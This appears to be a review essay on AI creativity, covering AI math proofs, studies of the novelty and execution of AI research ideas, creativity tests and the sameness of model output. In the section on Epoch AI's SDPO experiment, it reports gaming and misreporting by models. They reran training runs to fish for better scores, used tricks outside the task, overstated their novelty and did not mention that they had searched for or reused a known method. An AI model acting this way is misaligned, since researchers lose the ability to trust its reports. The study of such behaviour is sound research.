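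Mathematicians could also compare OpenAI's proof with the pair's unpublished drafts. If both contained the same unusual choice of constants or the same unnecessary step, and nothing in the literature explained it, that would be strong evidence of copying. A search for matching sentences would be much less useful. The most direct test would be to rerun the system with a model trained only on data from before the pair began using Codex. If it found a similar proof, OpenAI's system didn't need their drafts. If it failed, we would learn less, because the cause might be bad luck or the older model's weaker abilities.

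The copying reading would still be wrong, whatever such an inquiry found. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem and believed they had solved a weakened version of Navier–Stokes, but they didn't claim a proof for the full equations. Even if the model had learned from their drafts, it would still have had to go beyond them to prove a theorem that nobody had proved. The inquiry would matter much more for the recombination reading and for deciding who deserves credit. Buckmaster credited the basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

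### Solving problems and choosing them

Defenders of the boundary reading can maintain it only by redrawing the boundary after each of these results. None of the proofs existed at the knowledge cutoff of the model that found them, and one answered a question that had been open since 1859. Gowers thinks we are unlikely to find anything that mathematicians can do but current models can't do even in principle. At most, he thinks, we might find things that people still do much more efficiently.

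AI has also solved too many hard problems for luck to be a likely explanation, which matters for the part of the authorship reading that we can test. Models from two companies solved famous problems in geometry, algebra, number theory and the study of fluids within about six months. OpenAI also released 377 results in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt, according to the Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. A success rate would be more informative than these counts.

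In nearly all of these cases, though, a person chose the question. Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture, Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, and OpenAI took its targets from mathematicians' lists. Buzzard told Roytburg that when people try to get machines to ask questions, the results are "abysmal", because the questions are boring, obviously true or obviously false. He pointed out that mathematicians name great problems after the people who posed them. The partial result that Claude came across while failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis is a small exception, but it still came from work on someone else's question.

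The results provide even less evidence about AI's ability to build theories. A model working on a famous conjecture has a precise goal, and a proof checker can confirm that it has succeeded, but no comparable check can confirm that a new definition is worth having. Litt observes that many people in his own field, arithmetic geometry, work on long research programmes rather than single problems. He wrote in May that AI had so far had little effect there, though he didn't expect that to last. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. The natural test is whether mathematicians adopt the concepts that a model invents and keep using them, which could take years to find out.

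## Are AI research ideas new, and do they work?

Mathematicians can have a computer check an AI's proof, but most fields have no verifier that quick or reliable. If a model proposes a new way to stop chatbots from making things up, testing it may take weeks of work. Asking experts to rate the idea is much quicker, so most studies of AI's research ideas have relied on ratings. In the best-known study, experts rated AI's ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. But when other researchers carried out some of the AI and human ideas, the AI's lead disappeared.

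### Rating ideas on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Of these, 49 each wrote a research idea and 79 reviewed ideas (24 did both). Every idea was about prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better results. Prompting projects need little computing power, so others could later carry them out. The writers chose from seven topics, such as coding and factual accuracy, and the AI wrote one idea on the same topic for each human idea. Writers had ten days and earned $300 each, and the five with the best-rated ideas got another $1,000.

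The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. For each topic, it worked like this:

1. The model searched for up to 120 related papers and ranked them.
2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas, with ten of the papers' titles and abstracts in each prompt.
3. A program discarded ideas that were too similar to others.
4. The model expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals.
5. It compared the proposals in pairs over five rounds, as in a Swiss chess tournament, and the proposals with the most wins went to the reviewers.

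The model had some skill at the last step, selecting proposals. When Si and colleagues showed it one accepted and one rejected conference paper, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. But when Si chose a second set of 49 AI proposals by hand, only 17 were also in the model's selection.

The third step removed about 95% of the ideas as duplicates, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and included an instruction not to repeat them. So 4,000 attempts produced only about 200 different ideas. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find rare good ideas by generating more ideas.

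A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style to hide whether a human or an AI had written each one. In a small test, experts then guessed the author correctly only half the time, no better than chance. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to show whether the difference in feasibility was real.

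### Carrying the ideas out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or the AI had written it. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours on their projects, and each wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

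The table compares the scores of the same 43 ideas before and after this work, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | 19 human ideas: before | After | 24 AI ideas: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and each difference was statistically significant. Excitement about the AI's ideas, for example, fell by 1.76 points, while excitement about the human ideas rose slightly. The AI's ideas now scored lower than the human ideas on all four measures, reversing the earlier ranking.

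The evidence that the human ideas were better is weaker. If we count each project once, none of the differences after execution is statistically significant. Three of the four are significant if we count all 181 reviews separately, but several reviews of the same paper aren't independent evidence. The researchers also spent an average of about 19 hours more on each human idea, which may have helped those projects a little, although reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups.

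Before the projects began, the "effectiveness" score was a prediction, so its fall means the first reviewers had expected too much of the AI's ideas. The fall in the novelty score is harder to explain, because carrying out an idea can't make it less new. Either the first reviewers rated the AI's ideas too high or the second reviewers rated them too low. The second group's judgement is probably better, because they had seen a full paper and its results.

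An idea's scores on paper generally did not predict its later scores well. Among the AI's ideas, those that had sounded most exciting tended to end up less exciting than the others.

These results give only limited support to the remix claim. After the ideas were carried out, reviewers saw no clear difference in novelty between the AI's ideas and those of working researchers, so if the AI was only remixing, the researchers were remixing about as much. The AI's more obvious weakness was that its ideas worked less well than they sounded. Both studies also tested a single model from 2024 in one narrow field, so we can't infer from them how good the models of late 2026 are.

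### Ideas that match existing papers

A reviewer may also think an idea is new because they haven't read the paper that already contains it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research was plagiarised and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 that Si and colleagues' system wrote on topics the experts knew well, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own experiments and writes them up.

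The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two existing papers point by point). A score of 4 meant that much of the method was a mixture of two or three earlier papers. Whenever a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors to ask whether they agreed.

Those authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases, or 24%. Seven of these were direct copies of a method and five were mixtures. Including the cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors, the total is 18, or 36%. The experts considered two of the 50 documents completely original and found slight or partial overlap with earlier work in the other 30.

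One of the confirmed copies was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal for measuring how uncertain a language model is about its answers, which Si and colleagues had published as an example. The reviewers in the first study hadn't noticed that a 2023 paper had already described the same method in different words. For instance, the AI wrote "resonance graph" where the paper had "weighted adjacency matrix".

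Software didn't detect the copying either. Si and colleagues' system included a step that searched for similar papers, but that step rejected only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested such checks by having GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When they gave a language model both the disguised proposal and the original, it detected the match about 89% of the time. When the model had to find the original with a search engine, the figure fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 cases it was tested on. Language models are fairly good at comparing two papers, so the hard part is finding the right paper to compare.

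The 24% figure may be too high. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that people who expect plagiarism are more likely to see it. The figure takes into account four cases in which the earlier authors thought the expert's score was too high by two points or more, but those authors aren't neutral judges either, since researchers may be quick to recognise their own ideas in other people's work. Each expert also chose which three of five proposals to examine, and might have picked the ones that looked most familiar.

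A bigger problem is that the experts didn't examine any proposals by people. Researchers often reinvent things without knowing it, and conference reviewers often complain that a submission repeats earlier work, so we can't tell whether 24% is unusually high without a comparison. We also can't tell whether the model remembered each method or worked it out again. The idea is old either way, but the difference matters for the remix claim. The confirmed copies are public, though, so anyone can compare them with the originals. They show that a model can present an old idea as new, and that its wording can keep experts from noticing.

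Newer systems might do better because they work in several steps. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar had six experts rate proposals from five kinds of system. A system in which a model repeatedly criticised and revised its own draft scored 2.17 out of 5 for novelty, while two systems with more elaborate designs each scored 4.17. But nobody searched for the sources of these proposals, so the high scores may have the same cause as those in Si and colleagues' first study.

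### How AI's ideas differ from people's

An AI's ideas might each look reasonable but be too similar as a group. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started with 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked each model for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the human and AI ideas, including its own, by the kind of research gap they addressed and the kind of method they used.

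| | Human papers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas motivated by a missing connection between separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Ideas whose main method was to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

People more often set out to explain something, measure it or find out where it fails. To compare the overall mix of ideas, Chen and colleagues used the total variation distance,

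$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |P(c) - Q(c)|,$$

where $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ are the shares of human and AI ideas in category $c$. This is the smallest share of the AI's ideas that would have to change category for the two mixes to match. For the kind of gap, it was 0.35 for the closest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.52 for the furthest.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that AI mostly recombines, or in Boden's terms that its creativity is mainly combinational, because the task itself encouraged combination. The models received a handful of papers and were told to find gaps across them, so it's no surprise that they often proposed connecting the papers. The human authors had no such instructions and could also get ideas from experiments, colleagues and failed projects. A fairer test would give people the same short reading list and the same prompt.

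The AI's combinations also weren't necessarily shallow. The model that sorted the ideas flagged 0.1% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 as superficial combinations, compared with 20.6% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models access to papers published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. It then compared the proposals with papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

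Another language model summarised every paper and proposal under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, it looked at the five most similar AI proposals and checked whether any of them matched under each heading. Rare matches counted for more. If a share $p$ of human papers match another human paper under some heading, a match there has a weight of

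$$w = -\log_2 p.$$

If half of papers match another on the type of contribution, but only one in 16 matches on the approach, then a match on type has a weight of 1 and a match on approach has a weight of 4. The score is the total weight of the matches divided by the total possible weight.

On this measure the AI proposals reached only 18% of the human level, which is how well the 2026 papers matched one another. The papers' own score was only 11–14%, depending on the area, so the AI's average score was about 2%. The models did somewhat better at citing the same literature as people, reaching 26% of the human level. Zhong and colleagues also generated up to 17 times as many proposals, but the scores levelled off far below the human level.

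A low score could mean that a model's ideas were poor, or that they were so original that nobody else had thought of them. A model could also score well without much originality, by proposing what everyone in the field was about to do anyway. The 2026 papers also had an unfair advantage, because they could build on discoveries made in 2026.

To settle this, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the AI proposals lower, especially on how likely they were to succeed, and rated the AI proposals that matched no human paper lowest. This suggests most of the unmatched ideas were weak rather than ahead of their time. Experts can misjudge ideas on paper, but Si and colleagues' experts erred by rating the AI's ideas too high. If Zhong and colleagues' experts made the same mistake, the AI's ideas were even weaker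 than the ratings suggest.

The models also usually matched researchers on problems and motivations, but they seldom proposed the approaches and plans that researchers went on to use.

AI does sometimes propose ideas before researchers publish them, though. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 3,000 proposals based on 30 recent papers. They found that 407 of the proposals, or about 14%, had at least one contribution that appeared in research published after March 2026 and none that appeared in the earlier papers they checked. The model's training data ended in January 2026, so it couldn't have copied the later research.

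That is evidence against the boundary reading, but it isn't very strong. A language model judged the matches, and it compared each proposal with only the eight most similar earlier papers, so it may have missed older sources. Ideas that people publish within a few months are also likely to be fairly obvious next steps. These comparisons suggest that AI can often find a sensible next step but is worse than good researchers at choosing a method that will work. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could come up with something nobody in the field was close to.

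### Models as judges of novelty

An AI system can write thousands of proposals in a day, more than anyone can pay experts to read, so developers often use a language model to decide which ones are new. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, tested this approach on 1,381 ideas from conference papers that human reviewers had already scored. The models gave reasons similar to the reviewers' but often gave quite different scores.

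*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, October 2026) found that language models' judgments of novelty can change greatly with the wording of the prompt. The study used papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, whose reviewers had agreed that the work was or wasn't original. It paired each original paper with a less original one, or with an AI-written idea, and asked six language models which was more novel. In some cases, telling a model that reviewers had found one of the ideas novel and the other not changed its answer on more than half of the pairs and shifted its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, occasionally to below chance. The same change in wording made some models more accurate and others less so. Letting the models reason for longer or read related papers made little difference.

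Sternlicht and colleagues also asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs of human and AI ideas. The professor preferred the human idea every time and didn't consider any of the AI ideas novel. The human ideas had an advantage because they came from some of the best papers at the conference, while the AI ideas came from an older model that was given only the name of the research area. The researchers hadn't intended the comparison to be fair. The result is more useful for assessing the AI judges, because the best of them had got 25 of those 30 pairs wrong.

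Liu and colleagues tested seven existing novelty checks. The checks that caught the most copied ideas also rejected the most ideas that researchers later published.

They got better results by splitting each proposal into two or three claims and comparing each claim with earlier work. Their check caught 97% of disguised papers and rejected only 1.5% of the ideas that people later published. But it had to find each source among at most 20 papers, while a real search covers millions. Gupta and Pruthi had found that the search was the hard part. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, disguised the papers, wrote the new ideas and gave the final verdicts, so the check might do worse on text from other models or from people.

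These problems limit what we can learn from studies that use AI judges. *AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the ideas 33 models produced when researchers chose their reading with those they produced when they searched the literature themselves. Searching made the ideas more feasible, clear and specific, but no more original. The finding about originality may be true, but three language models assigned the scores. They did have to justify each score with earlier papers found by a search.

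Making a million attempts was practical for FunSearch because simple arithmetic showed which ones had worked. Generating research proposals the same way and using a language model to verify them will probably produce many that only look new.

### Reinventing a training method

Researchers can avoid judging an idea's novelty from its written description if they set a measurable goal. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, did this by asking models to improve how language models learn. The aim, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), was to see whether AI could match a method that people had recently invented and the models had never seen.

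The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduced in January 2026. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program gets only a low score. SDPO uses the error message that the computer usually produces, which explains what went wrong. The model re-evaluates its attempt with the error message added to its input, and training shifts it towards what it would have written if it had known about the error from the start.

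Epoch gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a strong existing method to improve on. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Any new method with a benefit similar to SDPO's would have counted, not only SDPO itself.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and some of the improvement came from tricks outside the task. Epoch corrected for both problems and put the figure at 15%. Even that seemed to come from copying methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

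The models' reports made these results look better than they were. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which raises the best score by luck alone. If a useless method's score varies randomly from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The models' working notes show that they understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol's report didn't mention them. Both models also overstated how new their methods were and barely acknowledged the work they had drawn on. The researchers had to check every result themselves, which reduced the benefit of using AI.

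By the time Epoch finished, there were newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. It had searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO", but didn't mention SDPO in its report. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 couldn't match the original paper's result even when Epoch gave it the paper's text.

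This makes the experiment harder to interpret as a test of originality. If a model can't get a method to work even when given instructions, its failure to invent one may have more to do with its skill at running experiments than with its ideas. SDPO is also arguably a recombination, because it joins reinforcement learning to distillation, an older technique in which one model learns to imitate another's output. A model that could only recombine known methods could therefore have found it in principle. The experiment also used only one task, and the models might have done better or worse with a different hidden method.

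Other tests have had similar results. The AI company Prime Intellect had models without internet access look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. The starting method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but none of them found a fundamentally new method, and the best solutions all used techniques similar to published ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also lists a lack of creativity and judgement among the current limits of AI agents, though it says better training might overcome them.

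### Ideas tested in the laboratory

In biology, an experiment can sometimes show whether an AI's idea is right. The most famous example is the AI co-scientist, which Google announced in February 2025. It is a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses.

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave the co-scientist a question his team had spent years on. Certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria in virus-like particles, and the team wanted to know how the same pieces had got into so many species. They had found the answer but hadn't yet published it. The DNA carries instructions for the particle's shell but not for its tail, which determines what species the particle can infect, so it uses tails from various viruses. Within two days, the co-scientist had proposed the same explanation and ranked it first.

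New Scientist then pointed out that much of the answer had already been published. A 2023 paper by Penadés's team, which the co-scientist had access to, showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The co-scientist still had to work out that the DNA could use tails from viruses that infect other species. Penadés accepted that every part of the answer had been published, but said that the system had put them together.

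The co-scientist didn't copy its answer, because nobody had published it, but recombination is a very good description of what it did. The result was useful because it pointed to the right explanation for a puzzle that had taken specialists years to solve. It doesn't show how often the system can do this. Si and colleagues note that laboratory checks of this kind had covered only one or two AI ideas at a time, too few to draw general conclusions.

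Ideas are easier to test in large numbers in protein design. Designers often want a protein that sticks to a chosen target, as many drugs do. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so a chain of just 100 has about $10^{130}$ possible sequences. Almost none of them would stick to a particular target, so even a one-in-ten success rate would be very good for an AI. A laboratory can test many designs at once and keep the ones that work, so the failures matter relatively little.

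A binding test doesn't measure how original a design is, though. Proteins are built from the same 20 amino acids, so calling a design a recombination on that basis would mean little. A better test would compare a design's shape, and the way it binds its target, with those of known proteins.

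## Creativity tests and the sameness of AI output

Psychologists measure creativity with tests that take a few minutes, so researchers can give them to 100,000 people and to any number of models. On these tests, good language models do about as well as the average person or better, but worse than the most creative people. But the tests score one answer at a time. When researchers compare many answers, they find that a model's answers are far more alike than answers from different people.

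### Two standard tests

In the Alternative Uses Task, people think of new uses for an everyday object, and human raters or software score the answers for originality. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brick, for which building a house is a typical answer and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one.

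In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program looks up each word's embedding, a list of numbers based on which other words tend to appear near it in text. It measures the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For $N$ words with embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_N$, the score is

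$$100 - 100 \times \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(v_i, v_j),$$

or 100 minus the average similarity of all the pairs, as a percentage. The original version of the test uses the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs.

Suppose someone names just three words, "shoes", "soccer" and "rosemary", and the similarities (invented here) are 0.45 for shoes and soccer, 0.10 for shoes and rosemary, and 0.05 for soccer and rosemary. The average is 0.20, so the score is 80. If the person replaces "soccer" with "glacier", and its similarities to the other two words are 0.08 and 0.12, the average falls to 0.10 and the score rises to 90. Zhuo and colleagues' sample of 26,585 people averaged about 81.

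### How models compare with people

The largest comparison, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), used the word test on 100,000 people. Several models released between January 2023 and June 2025 scored higher than the average person, but no model's average matched the average of the top half of people.

This comparison is demanding because the researchers chose the top people by their scores on the same test, then compared them with each model's typical answer. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, and the average of the top tenth at about the 96th. A model could therefore score higher than three quarters of people and still fall below the average of the top half.

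*Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026) compared answers from about 10,000 people with about 200,000 answers from models. According to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), both groups averaged about 79, but people's scores ranged from around 35 to 95 and the models' from 70 to 85, so the models produced neither the worst answers nor the best.

Results on the Alternative Uses Task are similar. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, tested 14 models, all of which scored above the average of 151 people. Only 3 of the models' 1,061 responses reached the level of the top tenth of people, compared with about 106 if the models had matched people at the top end. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, found that chatbots scored higher on average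 than 256 people, but that the best human ideas were at least as good as the chatbots'.

*Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) found no significant difference on its word-association test between leading models and a representative sample of American adults, while professional actors scored higher than both. Using actors as the comparison group avoids the problem of choosing the most creative people by their scores on the same test.

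Making models larger hasn't closed the gap. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models, including some from 2026, and found that scores on the word test rose with size, but with diminishing returns. The curve they fitted peaks around 100 billion parameters and then declines, though they had to guess the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Newer models aren't always better either. GPT-4o did much worse in Haase and colleagues' word test in 2025 than GPT-4 had in 2023.

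### What a high score shows

In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) had a program draw 500 lists of random nouns from a dictionary, and no family of models scored higher on the word test than these lists did. Random words score well because they are far apart in meaning, but nobody would call the program creative. The test works better for people, whose scores correlate with their scores on other creativity tests, probably because people find it hard to think of words at random.

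Nakajima and colleagues therefore proposed a version in which the words must also relate to a cue. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's words included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Smaller models often did best on this version, while the more advanced ones chose words that fitted the cue well but were more alike.

The models may also have seen the tests in their training data. Haase and colleagues found that naming the Divergent Association Task in the prompt raised the models' average from about the 53rd percentile of human scores to the 60th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from the 49th to the 78th. This suggests that some models had learned what kind of answer scores well, although the name may just have made the instructions clearer. Haase and colleagues suspect that the models did consistently well on the alternative uses test because it is common in AI research, and so perhaps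 in training data.

Even for people, these tests are a weak guide to creativity in general. Haase and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies that found a correlation of 0.27 between this kind of test and other measures of creativity, so the test scores explain only about 7% of the variation in those measures.

The scores are therefore weak evidence for or against the remix claim. Naming ten unrelated nouns only requires choosing from existing words, so even a perfect score couldn't refute the claim. A model's failure to match the top tenth of people doesn't support it either, since most people also fail to match them.

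### Repetition within and between models

The word test has provided better evidence about how often the same words come up, which it doesn't score. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists, and "microscope" in 70% of GPT-4's. The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. When Shen and his colleagues drew 1,000 words at random from each group's answers, they got 577 different words from people and 181 from AI.

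A model has no memory of its earlier answers, so it might be fairer to compare it with one person who takes the test hundreds of times and forgets each attempt. That person might repeat words too. But when millions of people use the same few models, the comparison that matters is between a crowd that uses AI and one that doesn't.

In an experiment published in 2024, Doshi and Hauser found this effect in fiction. Readers rated stories written with help from AI as better, so each writer had a good reason to use it. But, as Haase and colleagues note, those stories were more alike than stories written without AI.

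In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models repeat themselves when answering real users' requests. They had each model answer 100 open-ended chatbot requests 50 times each, turned every answer into an embedding, and measured similarity as in the word test. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

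Different models also produced similar outputs, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page, though as members of the same family they probably shared much of their training.

Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor about time". The answers from 25 models seemed to form two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and there were many rarer comparisons, such as a glacier and a calligrapher. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues also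 found a river in 90.2% of the answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. The answers were therefore repetitive, but they had one common metaphor and many rare ones instead of two groups.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is to the comparison with random pairs. Two answers to the same request share a topic, and usually a length and tone, so they will be more similar than answers to different requests even when their ideas differ. To allow for this, Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that the random pairs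 aren't a matched baseline.

Neither team compared the models with people. "Time is a river" is a very old metaphor, so people might choose it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers they received.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares models with humans at choosing sentences rather than writing them, using sentences that models picked out of texts and those that readers had marked. Agreement between two models rose from 0.056 for 2024 models to 0.178 for 2026 models, while agreement between readers was about 0.04. Part of this gap came from how the researchers selected the sentences, and the gap halved when they treated models and readers alike.

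### Whether models are becoming more alike

Whether models are converging depends on how researchers measure similarity. Using embeddings, Patel, Crossman and colleagues found in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) that answers from different model families had grown steadily closer in meaning over three years.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used 25 measures, including vocabulary, grammar and layout. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 requests. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between answers from the same model, from different models, and from random pairs across all the requests. They then combined these into

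$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{different}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{same}}},$$

which is 1 if two models differ no more than two answers from the same model do, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs.

| What the measure compares | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
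| Shared wording | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| How the answer opens | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Models therefore tend to express similar things in different words. The random pairs again come mostly from different requests, so $N$ is more useful for comparing the rows than for measuring how alike the models are overall.

Qiu and colleagues also compared five families of models from 2024 to 2026. Each model's answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed. Different models moved 10% closer on the embedding measure, which agrees with Patel and colleagues, but 9.6% further apart on the sentence-by-sentence measure. The sentence-by-sentence measure deserves more weight because it agreed better with people's judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing (a correlation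 of 0.61, compared with 0.42). The evidence that each model is becoming more repetitive is therefore better than the evidence that all models are becoming the same.

### Good single answers and repetitive collections

A model can do well on a creativity test and still be repetitive, because the test scores each answer separately. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 beat 96% of people on the word test when it always chose the most probable next token. With that setting, a model should give the same list every time, so a thousand runs would each beat 96% of people but produce only ten different words in total.

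Less extreme favourites have a similar effect. Suppose a model gives its favourite idea 80% of the time and each of 20 others 1% of the time. In 100 answers, it will on average produce

$$1 + 20 \times (1 - 0.99^{100}) \approx 14$$

different ideas. If 100 people each pick at random from 100 equally likely ideas, they will produce about 63. A judge who saw one answer from each group might rate them equally, and would have no way of noticing the difference.

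Repetition is therefore evidence about how much a model's ideas vary, not about whether any one of them is new. It doesn't support the copying reading, since a model could repeat a sentence that appears nowhere in its training data. It gives some support to a weaker form of the boundary reading, in which models usually produce only a small part of the range of ideas they could. This is a problem for anyone who wants many different ideas, as with the AI research proposals that were mostly duplicates. But a mathematician needs only one proof that works, and a model that usually gives the same answer may still occasionally give a different and better one.

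Neuroscience News, reporting on a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, suggests that the repetition is inherent to language models, since it appears in all the major ones. But developers train these models in similar ways, which could also explain the repetition.

### How tuning narrows a model's output

After pretraining, developers usually tune a model to give the kinds of answers that people prefer. In a common form of this training, people compare pairs of answers, and from their choices the developers estimate a score $r(y)$ for each answer $y$. They then train the model to write high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original probabilities $p_0(y)$. The best compromise between these two aims is

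$$p(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further.

Suppose a model starts with five equally likely metaphors for time, and people slightly prefer the river, choosing it over any of the others 57% of the time. In the usual way of turning choices into scores, that is an advantage of about 0.3. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the training multiplies the river's probability by $e^3 \approx 20$ relative to the others, so it rises from 20% to

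$$\frac{20}{20 + 4} \approx 83\%.$$

A mild preference among raters has turned into an answer that the model gives almost every time. If several companies' raters share that preference, their models will usually give the same answer, even if the companies never copy from one another.

Qiu and colleagues found this pattern in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two models whose developers have published versions from successive stages of training. The distance in meaning between models' answers fell from 0.252 after training on example answers to 0.172 after preference tuning. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced it only slightly further, to 0.164. But the models' ways of opening and closing an answer grew more distinct during preference tuning.

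Preference tuning probably isn't the only cause of the sameness. Qiu and colleagues cite research by Karouzos and colleagues in which variety collapsed at different stages depending on the training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may also share data sources or train on text that other models wrote. Some of the lost variety may not be worth having. Shypula and colleagues, whom Qiu and colleagues also cite, found that a tuned model's answers can be less varied overall even though its good answers are no less varied.

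### Whether prompts and sampling can restore variety

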